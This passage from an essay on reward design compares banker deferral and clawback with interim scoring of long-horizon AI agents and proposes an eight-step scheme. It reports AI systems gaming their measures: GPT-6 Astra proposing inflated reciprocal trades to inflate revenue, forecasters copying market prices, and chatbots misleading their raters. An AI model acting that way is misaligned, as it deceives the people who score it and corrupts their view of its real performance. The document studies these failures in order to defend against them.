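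Banks can also adjust pay in response to deferral rules. In *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, Sakalauskaite and Harris studied six major UK banks from 2014 to 2019 and found some evidence that longer mandatory deferral went with higher total pay and a smaller deferred share of bonuses. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if bankers dislike waiting and can bargain for higher pay in return.

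Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2017) argue that shareholders may deliberately undo the effect of clawback. If a bank is too big for the government to let fail, its shareholders gain from risks because taxpayers bear part of the losses. Suppose a gamble succeeds half the time, and clawback costs the chief executive 10 whenever it fails. Shareholders can cancel the deterrent by adding 10 to the bonus for success. Tanaka and Thanassoulis find that deferral doesn't solve this problem either, and suggest limiting how steeply pay can rise with the bank's value.

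### Why taking back the excess does not deter

Even without such adjustments, an agent can profit from a false mark if the worst that can happen is having to return the money. Suppose the agent receives a share s of a false gain M. The firm discovers this with probability q and takes the money back, and a dollar lost at that time counts as δ dollars today. The agent's expected gain is:

sM − qδsM = sM(1 − qδ)

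If q is 0.6 and δ is 0.9, the agent keeps 46% of the false reward on average. To remove the gain, the firm has to take 1/(qδ), or about 1.85, times the excess whenever it discovers one. The table compares this penalty with other arrangements for a false reward of 100:

| What the firm does | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Pays at once and never reclaims | 100 |
| Pays half at once and withholds half | 68 |
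| Pays at once and reclaims 100 on discovery | 46 |
| Withholds everything until settlement | 36 |
| Pays at once and takes 185 on discovery | 0 |

Withholding the full reward still leaves a gain of 36 because the firm pays the agent whenever it fails to notice the problem. Changes in a mark cancel out over a project's life only if the firm always learns the outcome and charges interest, which makes qδ effectively 1.

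Based on the UK figures, the multiple for bankers might be higher. If a bank catches 70% of problems, the banker loses the money after four years, and each year of delay multiplies the penalty's value by 0.9, the penalty has to be about 2.2 times the excess. The real multiple is probably higher still, since the 70% presumably leaves out problems that nobody discovered.

A large penalty also falls on honest agents. An agent whose marks are too high as often as they are too low would lose 1.85 for each dollar of overstatement the firm discovered and gain at most 1 for each dollar of understatement. It would do better to understate its marks or avoid uncertain projects. A study summarized by Warwick Business School warns that clawback based on outcomes could make banks too cautious, and recommends basing it on how bankers managed the risk. The firm can also reduce the penalty by spending more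 on checking. If q rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the multiple falls from 1.85 to 1.23.

### How long to wait

A longer wait gives the firm more evidence, but an impatient agent wants more pay for waiting. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, work out the best time to pay. In their model, an agent chooses once between careful and careless work, and evidence about that choice arrives over time. The agent's annual discount rate is higher than the firm's by Δr. If the agent cares only about average pay, the firm should pay a bonus only for the record that points most strongly to careful work.

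For a loan officer, that record might be a loan that hasn't defaulted. Suppose loans default at a rate of 10% a year if the officer is careful and 30% if not. After t years, a careless officer's chance of a clean record is e^(−0.2t) times a careful officer's. A careless officer therefore gives up this share of the bonus's expected value:

I(t) = 1 − e^(−0.2t)

To make care worthwhile, the value of the bonus to a careful officer must be at least the cost of taking care divided by I(t). The firm must also compensate the officer for waiting, so its total cost is:

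cost of care × e^(Δr·t) / I(t)

The table shows this cost with Δr at 10% and the cost of care set to 1:

| Years of waiting | I(t) | Value of bonus to officer | Cost to firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 5.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

The firm should wait about five and a half years. In general, Hoffmann and colleagues show that it should wait until the growth rate of I(t) has fallen to Δr. If the agent has good job offers elsewhere, the firm has to match them and saves less by waiting, so it should pay sooner. It may then split the bonus between an early date, mainly to keep the agent, and a later one, when the evidence is better. It never needs more than two dates unless the agent dislikes risk or wants a steady income.

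The UK data offer a rough way to apply this rule. If only careless decisions led to bad outcomes, I(t) would rise in proportion to the share of problems discovered. That share grew by more than 40% between the third and fourth years, far more than any plausible Δr, so three years would be too short. The published figures don't show whether five would be better than four.

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, by the same three economists, models the effect of a regulator setting a minimum wait before pay. In the model, a moderate minimum reliably improves risk management only if the manager has good enough alternatives elsewhere. Otherwise, its effect depends on how quickly evidence arrives. A very long minimum always makes risk management worse.

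### Hidden tail risk

Some agents earn rewards by taking a small risk of a disaster that probably won't happen until after they have been rewarded. Settlement doesn't correct this because there is no false estimate to correct. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) proves that managers with no skill can use this method to capture much of the reward meant for skilled ones, even with deferral, clawback or penalties.

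An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), gives the example of a manager who raises $100 million and sells bets on an event that has a 10% chance of happening within a year. Each bet costs the buyer $100,000 and pays $1 million if the event happens. The manager sells 111 bets and puts all the money in government bills that yield 4%. If the event doesn't happen, the fund grows to $115.5 million. If it does, investors are left with about $4.5 million.

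The manager has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash. With the usual fees of 2% of assets and 20% of profits above the bills' return, the manager earns more than $19 million on average over those years, although the bets add nothing to the fund's expected value. An auditor who checked the fund's value at the end of each year would find nothing wrong.

More generally, a manager can use fair bets to multiply the fund by x with probability 1/x and lose everything otherwise. A manager who uses such bets to match a skilled rival who beats the market by 3% a year has a 1/1.03¹⁰, or 74%, chance of lasting ten years. Delaying the manager's pay for ten years doesn't solve the problem. If the market doubles in that time and the manager gets 20% of the fund's final excess over the market, the imitator has a 74% chance of earning $13.8 million on a $100 million fund. Making the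 manager invest in the fund doesn't help much either, because fair bets cost the manager nothing on average.

Foster and Young show that penalties drive away skilled managers as well as imitators, though *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* recommends negative fees after very poor results. Suppose each manager must deposit 100 and loses it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager could have earned an extra 34 by investing that money herself for ten years, so she will take the job only if the fee is above 34. The imitator has a 74% chance of collecting the fee and a 26% chance of losing the deposit, so he also breaks even at 34. A larger deposit raises both break-even fees equally. An imitator would need a higher fee than the skilled manager only if he disliked risk.

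*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* concludes that investors need to see a manager's positions and strategy, because no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Makarov and Plantin (2015) are more hopeful about a related problem, in which skilled managers gamble to look even better. In *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, they propose contracts whose payment dates depend on the manager's cumulative performance.

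The argument against penalties is weaker for AI agents. A model in training has no savings to invest elsewhere and can't turn down the job, so a developer can penalize disasters heavily without losing the good agents. But the penalty can only work if the disasters occur in training. If a shortcut ruins one project in 1,000 and the developer scores 500 projects that use it, there is a 61% chance that none of them fails. In that case, the developer would have to find the shortcut by examining how the agent worked.

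### Interim rewards that depend on the final result

A developer can also withhold rewards for intermediate steps until the agent finishes the task. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a language model to judge which of two long answers was better. The model could search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical research before deciding. Its reward was:

reward = J × (1 + λT)

Here J is 1 for a correct final judgement and 0 for a wrong one, T is the credit for choosing suitable search tools, and λ, normally 0.5, sets how much that credit counts. Because J multiplies everything, the model forfeits all its search credit if its judgement is wrong. The table compares this gated reward with two alternatives that Hu and colleagues tested, taking T as 1 for a good search and 0 for none:

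| Reward | Correct, good search | Correct, no search | Wrong, good search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Final judgement only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Search credit without a gate | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

When only the judgement earned reward, the model tended to guess without searching and performed noticeably worse. Without the gate, it searched far too much, probably because it could earn credit even when its judgement was wrong. Doubling λ in the gated version made no statistically significant difference. These results support gating, although Hu and colleagues don't give an accuracy figure for the version without a gate.

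Gating also discards some information. Hu and colleagues' training method compares five attempts at the same question. If the model is right 20% of the time, all five attempts will be wrong on about a third of questions. All five then score zero, so the model learns nothing about which search was best.

A gate depends on the accuracy of the final check. If the check misses 40% of wrong results, an agent that gets the result wrong still keeps 40% of its interim credit on average. The developer can bring that average to zero by withholding the credit and subtracting a further two-thirds of it whenever the check finds a failure. Hu and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about projects that take months to show a result, because the correct judgement was known as soon as the model answered.

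For those projects, the developer can store a record of the agent's work and train on it when the outcome arrives. By then, the agent may have changed. Many training methods adjust for this by weighting old work by how likely the current model is to produce it. If the current model is 1% less likely to take each of 500 steps, the record gets less than 1% of its original weight. Training the evaluator on the settled outcome may be more useful, since the evaluator could then score new work better.

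### Reversing an update

If the developer has already trained on a mark that proves wrong, it can't simply take the reward back, because subtracting the same reward later may not restore the model's old parameters. In a simple training method, an update changes the log-odds of the chosen action by:

step size × reward × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model would choose that action. Suppose the model is equally likely to choose method A or method B, and the developer wrongly gives it a reward of 1 for choosing A. With a step size of 4, its chance of choosing A rises to 88%. If the developer then gives the same choice a reward of −1, the chance falls only to 82%, because 1 − p is now much smaller.

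Real updates are much smaller, so reversing one immediately would nearly work. But after six months, the model has also learned from work it would not otherwise have done, and correcting the original score doesn't undo that.

The most thorough remedy is rollback, restoring a saved copy of the model from before the bad scores, but this also discards everything useful the model has learned since then. If each month's marks have an independent 10% chance of proving badly wrong six months later, a developer that always rolls back when they do has a 72% chance of having to do so for at least one of a year's twelve batches. The developer could retrain the restored copy on the stored work with corrected scores, which saves some of the useful learning but takes more computing. Some of that stored work would still come from a model that had learned from the bad scores.

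Delaying deployment is the closest equivalent of a holdback. The developer can train a candidate model on early marks while users keep an older model, and release the candidate only after enough of the marks have settled. Users wait longer for improvements, but the developer can discard a bad candidate before anyone relies on it. If the developer has already released the model's weights for download, it can't roll back the copies other people have.

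## A scoring scheme for long-horizon AI agents

A bad training update is hard to undo, so developers have to choose interim scores carefully. Researchers who test AI agents on simulated businesses already face this choice, because a simulation usually ends with unsold goods.

### Unsold stock in simulated businesses

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine and $500 in cash, and charged them a fee of $2 a day. It scored each model on its final net worth, which was the sum of its cash, the cash still in the machine, and its unsold products valued at the wholesale price it had paid.

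In the run with the highest net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered new products when the machine ran low instead of using its stored stock. Its account ended with no more than the original $500, but its net worth was at least $2,218, the model's average over five runs. So at least $1,700 of the score was unsold stock or uncollected cash. Real sales paid for the stock, but the score would have been the same if nobody wanted to buy what was left.

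According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of the test scores agents on their money balance after a simulated year, so unsold stock no longer counts.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes back to counting stock. Its agent starts with 40,000 yuan and runs 20 vending machines for 180 days. The agent's score is its cash plus the cost of every unexpired product it owns, including products in transit from the supplier. According to its instructions, buying stock "is not by itself a gain or a loss", and buying on credit doesn't change net assets either. This is ordinary accounting, but it means that an order on the last day doesn't lower the agent's score.

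In one run, the model Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, although some of them were not selling at all. It already had 2,158 units of one of these unsold products when it ordered another 80. By day 180, those 80 units would have lowered its score by only about 20 yuan in warehouse rent. If the score had counted only cash, they would have lowered it by their full purchase price. Shi and colleagues treat this as poor planning and don't connect it with the scoring rule. Kimi K3 also had the lowest average score of the five models, so the case doesn't show that hoarding raises scores.

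Cost is a safe starting value only if the agent can't influence the price it pays. Suppose two firms each own coffee that cost 100, and each sells its coffee to the other for 300. Both report a profit of 200 and now record their coffee at a cost of 300, although they have only swapped goods.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation where this can happen. Six AI agents run farms, roasters and shops that trade with one another for 90 days, and each tries to maximize its net income. At the end, the simulation values unsold coffee at its cost or its recent market price, whichever is lower. The market price is a median over the last 14 days, with a fixed ceiling, and it excludes trades between firms that sold to each other. If other firms pay 100 for the same coffee, both profits in the example disappear.

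The researchers then gave the two roasters a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra proposed selling goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both firms could report more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted. The valuation rule could not stop these trades from inflating revenue, because a sale at 300 adds 300 to revenue whatever the coffee is worth afterwards.

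### Forecasts of events that have not happened yet

Forecasting benchmarks have a similar problem with open questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scores AI models on the probabilities they give for future events. Many of the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, which combine many people's forecasts into one. The final score is the squared difference between the model's forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. In the original design, open questions from these platforms got an interim score, the squared difference between the model's forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast, until the outcome was known and the final score replaced it.

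Suppose the crowd puts an event at 60%, but its true chance is 80%. The table compares a model that copies the crowd with one that gives the true chance:

| Forecast | Interim score, crowd at 60% | Interim score, crowd moves to 75% | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (copied) | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.20 |
| 80% (independent) | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.16 |

At first, no forecast can score better than a copy of the crowd's forecast. A better forecaster can outscore the copy only after the crowd changes its mind or the outcome is known. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that a system that looks up the crowd's forecast "can trivially achieve gold standard performance" on open questions. They suggest measuring how much a system improves on the crowd.

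Models do copy the market's forecast when the prompt includes it, as it does in one version of the benchmark. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions at the time. Copying can therefore also produce good final scores if the market is accurate, although it reveals little about a model's own judgement.

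ForecastBench now adjusts for this by comparing each model's error with the market's. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), calculates that submitting the market price from the prompt would earn 70.9 points on the benchmark's scale, where always answering 50% earns 50. ForecastBench's own test models typically earned 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it unchanged.

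Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day forecasts were due. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The comparison is demanding because the due-date price was ten days newer than the price in the prompts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that a system from the company Cassi AI had outranked superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, on market questions. The institute cautions that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Cassi's system and the superforecasters also came closest to beating the market in Dominus's analysis, so some entries probably add information to the market price.

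*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes another benchmark, Prophet Arena, which avoids interim scores. It turns each forecast into a $1 bet at market prices and counts the return only after the event. If the prices are right, an agent that copies them as its forecasts gets back $1 per bet on average.

Market prices are also attractive as a training reward because they are available long before the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) sometimes uses them instead of outcomes, as approximations of true probabilities. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell from an outcome which search or reasoning step helped. A series of prices provides more frequent targets, but herding or thin trading can distort those prices.

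*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using outcomes alongside market prices, since a model trained only on prices would struggle to beat the market. It describes an earlier method that combined the two. If the market put an event at 60% and the event happened, any forecast between 60% and 75% counted as correct. This method rewards a model for moving from the market price toward the outcome, but it would count a forecast of 90% as wrong.

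### One shop under four rules

Suppose an agent runs a shop and ends the year with 600 in cash, plus stock that cost 400. It forecasts that the stock will sell for 1,000. The stock later sells for 500, so the realized total is 1,100.

On the last day, the agent could spend 100 on more of the same goods. The shop already has more than its customers want, so the extra goods will eventually bring in only 50. It could instead dump all its original stock on a trader for 200.

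A developer could score the shop by the agent's own forecast, by cost, by cash alone, or by an independent estimate. For the independent estimate, an evaluator that the agent can't influence looks at past sales and estimates that the original stock will bring in 600 and the extra goods 60. The developer deducts 20%, which leaves 480 for the original stock, then counts half of that immediately and withholds the other half until the stock sells.

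| Rule | Score at year's end | Change from buying | Change from dumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own forecast | 1,600 | +150 | −800 |
| Cost | 1,000 | 0 | −200 |
| Cash alone | 600 | −100 | +200 |
| Independent estimate with haircut and holdback | 840 | −76 | −40 |
| Realized total | 1,100 | −50 | −300 |

By its own forecast, the agent gains 1.5 for every 1 it spends, so it should spend all its cash on stock. If that gain isn't enough, it can also raise the forecast.

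Valuing stock at cost removes this incentive, but it leaves the agent with no reason to avoid a wasteful purchase. The score would still be 1,000 if the stock had become impossible to sell, unless the developer wrote down the stock's value, as CoffeeBench does.

Scoring by cash rewards the agent for dumping stock, even though this loses the shop 300. It also discourages good purchases, since spending 100 on goods that would sell for 150 next week lowers the score by 100. If the simulation ends on the day the score is taken, as in Vending-Bench 2, cash is the realized outcome and a good agent should run down its stock. The score is misleading only if the developer wants to know how well the agent would run a shop that stays open.

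The independent estimate discourages both mistakes, but only just in the case of dumping. If the trader offered 250 instead of 200, dumping would raise the year-end score by 10, because only 240 of the stock's value has counted so far. A holdback therefore makes the score behave more like cash until settlement. The agent has a good reason to wait only if its account stays open:

score at year's end = cash + w(1 − h)E

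added at settlement = sale proceeds − w(1 − h)E

E is the independent estimate, h is the haircut and w is the share that counts immediately. The shop gets 600 + 240 = 840 at the end of the year and another 260 when the stock sells for 500, for a total of 1,100. The estimate cancels out of the total, as marks do under full settlement, though a long wait would require interest on the 240.

The other three rules would also reach 1,100 if the developer settled them the same way. But under the agent's own forecast, the developer would have to take back 500, and anyone who made a decision before settlement would have relied on a score of 1,600.

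### The scheme in eight steps

The steps below follow a project from its start to its settlement.

1. Report the realized and estimated parts separately. The shop's report should show 600 in cash and an estimated 480 in stock, not a total of 1,080. Otherwise people may treat an estimate as money, as company boards seem to have done when they rewarded chief executives for securitization gains. The cost is that training eventually needs one number, so the developer still has to decide how much weight the estimate gets. The support is accounting evidence, and it is modest. Regulators could see Silicon Valley Bank's unrealized losses separately, but did too little about them.

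2. Credit nothing at the start based on information from the agent. New stock goes in at cost, and its value rises only when outside evidence, such as sales to customers, supports a higher figure. This stops the agent from earning a reward for an optimistic model on the day it signs a contract, as Enron did. The cost is that an agent that has found a real bargain must wait for its credit, and has less feedback to learn from until then. Enron and the later limits on day-one profit provide accounting support. The CoffeeBench swaps add some evidence from AI agents that even a purchase price needs checking if the buyer and seller can help each other.

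3. Keep the estimator out of the agent's reach. For the shop, the evaluator should take prices from the till and count the stock itself instead of relying on the agent's summary. This step has support from both accounting and AI experiments. Enron's appraisers accepted their client's assumptions, and chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead the customers who rated them. The cost is losing what only the agent knows, such as that a nearby school is about to close, unless the evaluator can check it at the source.

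4. Deduct for uncertainty and size. The deduction for uncertainty covers honest overestimates and doubtful evidence. The deduction for size stops the agent from valuing many similar items as if each were the only one. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where an agent runs up to four simulated online shops, price, season and promotion alone would have implied 128 sales of one accessory on a promotional Saturday. The shop sold nine, because the simulation limits how much demand one shop and one kind of product can attract. The main cost of deductions is that agents may avoid novel projects. Banking rules require both deductions, and experiments with cautious reward models offer partial support for the first. Applying market formulas for size to an AI agent's work is only an analogy.

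5. Withhold part of the reward until settlement. This limits what an agent can gain from a false estimate that nobody has discovered yet. *E-Commerce Bench* does something similar with money. After the agent ships an order, the payment stays in a separate account for nine days, and any refund in that time comes out of it. The drawback is the wait. One typical order brings in no cash until day 16, so an agent that sells at a profit can still go bankrupt. For a model in training, the cost is slower learning. The accounting evidence on deferred pay is mixed. The experiment with gated search rewards supports this step, but only for results known almost immediately.

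6. Settle gains and losses alike. Suppose the shop's stock is equally likely to sell for 100 or 500, and the agent has already received 240. If the developer adds to the reward after a good sale but never takes anything back, the agent ends up with 370 on average from stock worth 300. It then has a reason to prefer risky stock. The main support is the mathematics of settlement, and hedge-fund fees show the same failure in practice. The cost is keeping the agent's account open.

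7. Compare marks with results and publish the error. Otherwise, a bias can continue for years without anyone noticing. The developer should also publish the error of a simple alternative, much as Dominus recommends showing a copier's score on the ForecastBench leaderboard. In the shop, the agent's forecast was 500 too high and the independent estimate was 100 too high. But cost was only 100 too low, so this one sale gives no reason to think that the independent estimate was worth paying for. The comparison needs many results, including those of abandoned projects, which can be expensive to follow. The support comes from accounting studies of private-equity valuations and from the study that scored research ideas before and after execution.

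8. Take no irreversible decision on marks alone. Suppose a second agent ends the year with 900 in cash and no stock. It leads the first agent's 840, but loses by 200 once the first agent's stock has sold. A developer who has deleted the first agent by then can't correct the mistake. Keeping a saved copy costs little, but continuing a doubtful project for months can cost a lot, and some of these projects really will be failures. The support is mostly analogy, from the models and studies of fire sales.

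### Replaying the year

A developer can sometimes produce results that a company would have to wait for. *E-Commerce Bench* uses the same random numbers in every run, so two runs with identical actions end with the same amount of money. To find out what one purchase was worth, a developer could replay the year without it and compare the results, which an accountant can't do for a real company.

A simulation can also run until actual results replace the estimates. In AutoVend, every product expires within 90 days of reaching the warehouse. If the benchmark stopped new orders on day 180 and ran for about three more months, all the remaining stock would either sell or expire. Someone would still have to set prices and refill the machines during those months, so the results would depend partly on how well they did it. But where such a test is easy to run, the developer has much less need for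 an estimate, a haircut or a holdback.

Real events are harder to replay because the agent may see information from after the simulated date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) builds questions for a past date from a news archive and tries to remove web pages that contain later information. The developer can then score the forecasts immediately.

Paleka and colleagues explain why this is difficult. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because the question has already been resolved and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Search engines also leak information. A search for "January 6th" limited to pages from before 2020 still favours US politics, because the search engine has learned from later events. Old accounts can cause the same problem.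 Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001 after its collapse, and many databases no longer contain the original figures. A model tested on whether it could have spotted the trouble in 2000 might therefore be given numbers that nobody had at the time.

Training on past events also leaks information about outcomes. A model that has learned who won an election has an unfair advantage in predicting who won the earlier primaries. Training on events in date order avoids this, but then the model is trained only on short-term forecasts, because it has always already learned what happened just before each event.

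Replay can also help separate skill from luck. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 gives each party a 50% chance of winning the next US presidential election, and many of its questions depend on the winner. If it answers all of them as though one party were certain to win, it has a 50% chance of an excellent score. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, because such a gamble is unlikely to succeed in all of them. With a similar gamble in each of five independent periods, the chance would be about 3%. A developer can run these tests in a few days, while a fund manager might need most of a career to build a comparable record.

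### Finding errors faster than a trader

Accounting evidence may also understate the problem, because an agent in training can try far more things than a trader can. Suppose one valuation in 10,000 reveals a flaw in the scoring rule. A trader who makes 250 valuations a year has about a 2.5% chance of finding the flaw that year. An agent that makes one valuation in each of 100,000 training episodes would find it ten times on average, and training would then make valuations that exploit it more common.

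This simple arithmetic leaves out a good deal, including that traders look for flaws deliberately and learn from their colleagues, and that AI agents can also reason about how a grader works. But it suggests that an audit every three months, which may be reasonable for a fund, could come far too late for an agent that completes its training in a week. The developer should probably schedule checks by the number of episodes instead of the calendar.

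Replay makes this problem worse if the simulation is wrong, because every extra run gives the agent another chance to find the error. Shi and colleagues found that AutoVend's total simulated sales were within 0.7% of real sales from 67 vending machines. But they chose how simulated sales respond to price changes without checking that response against real customers. An agent trained there long enough could learn prices that work only in the simulation. A developer would need to try those prices on a few real machines before relying on the results.
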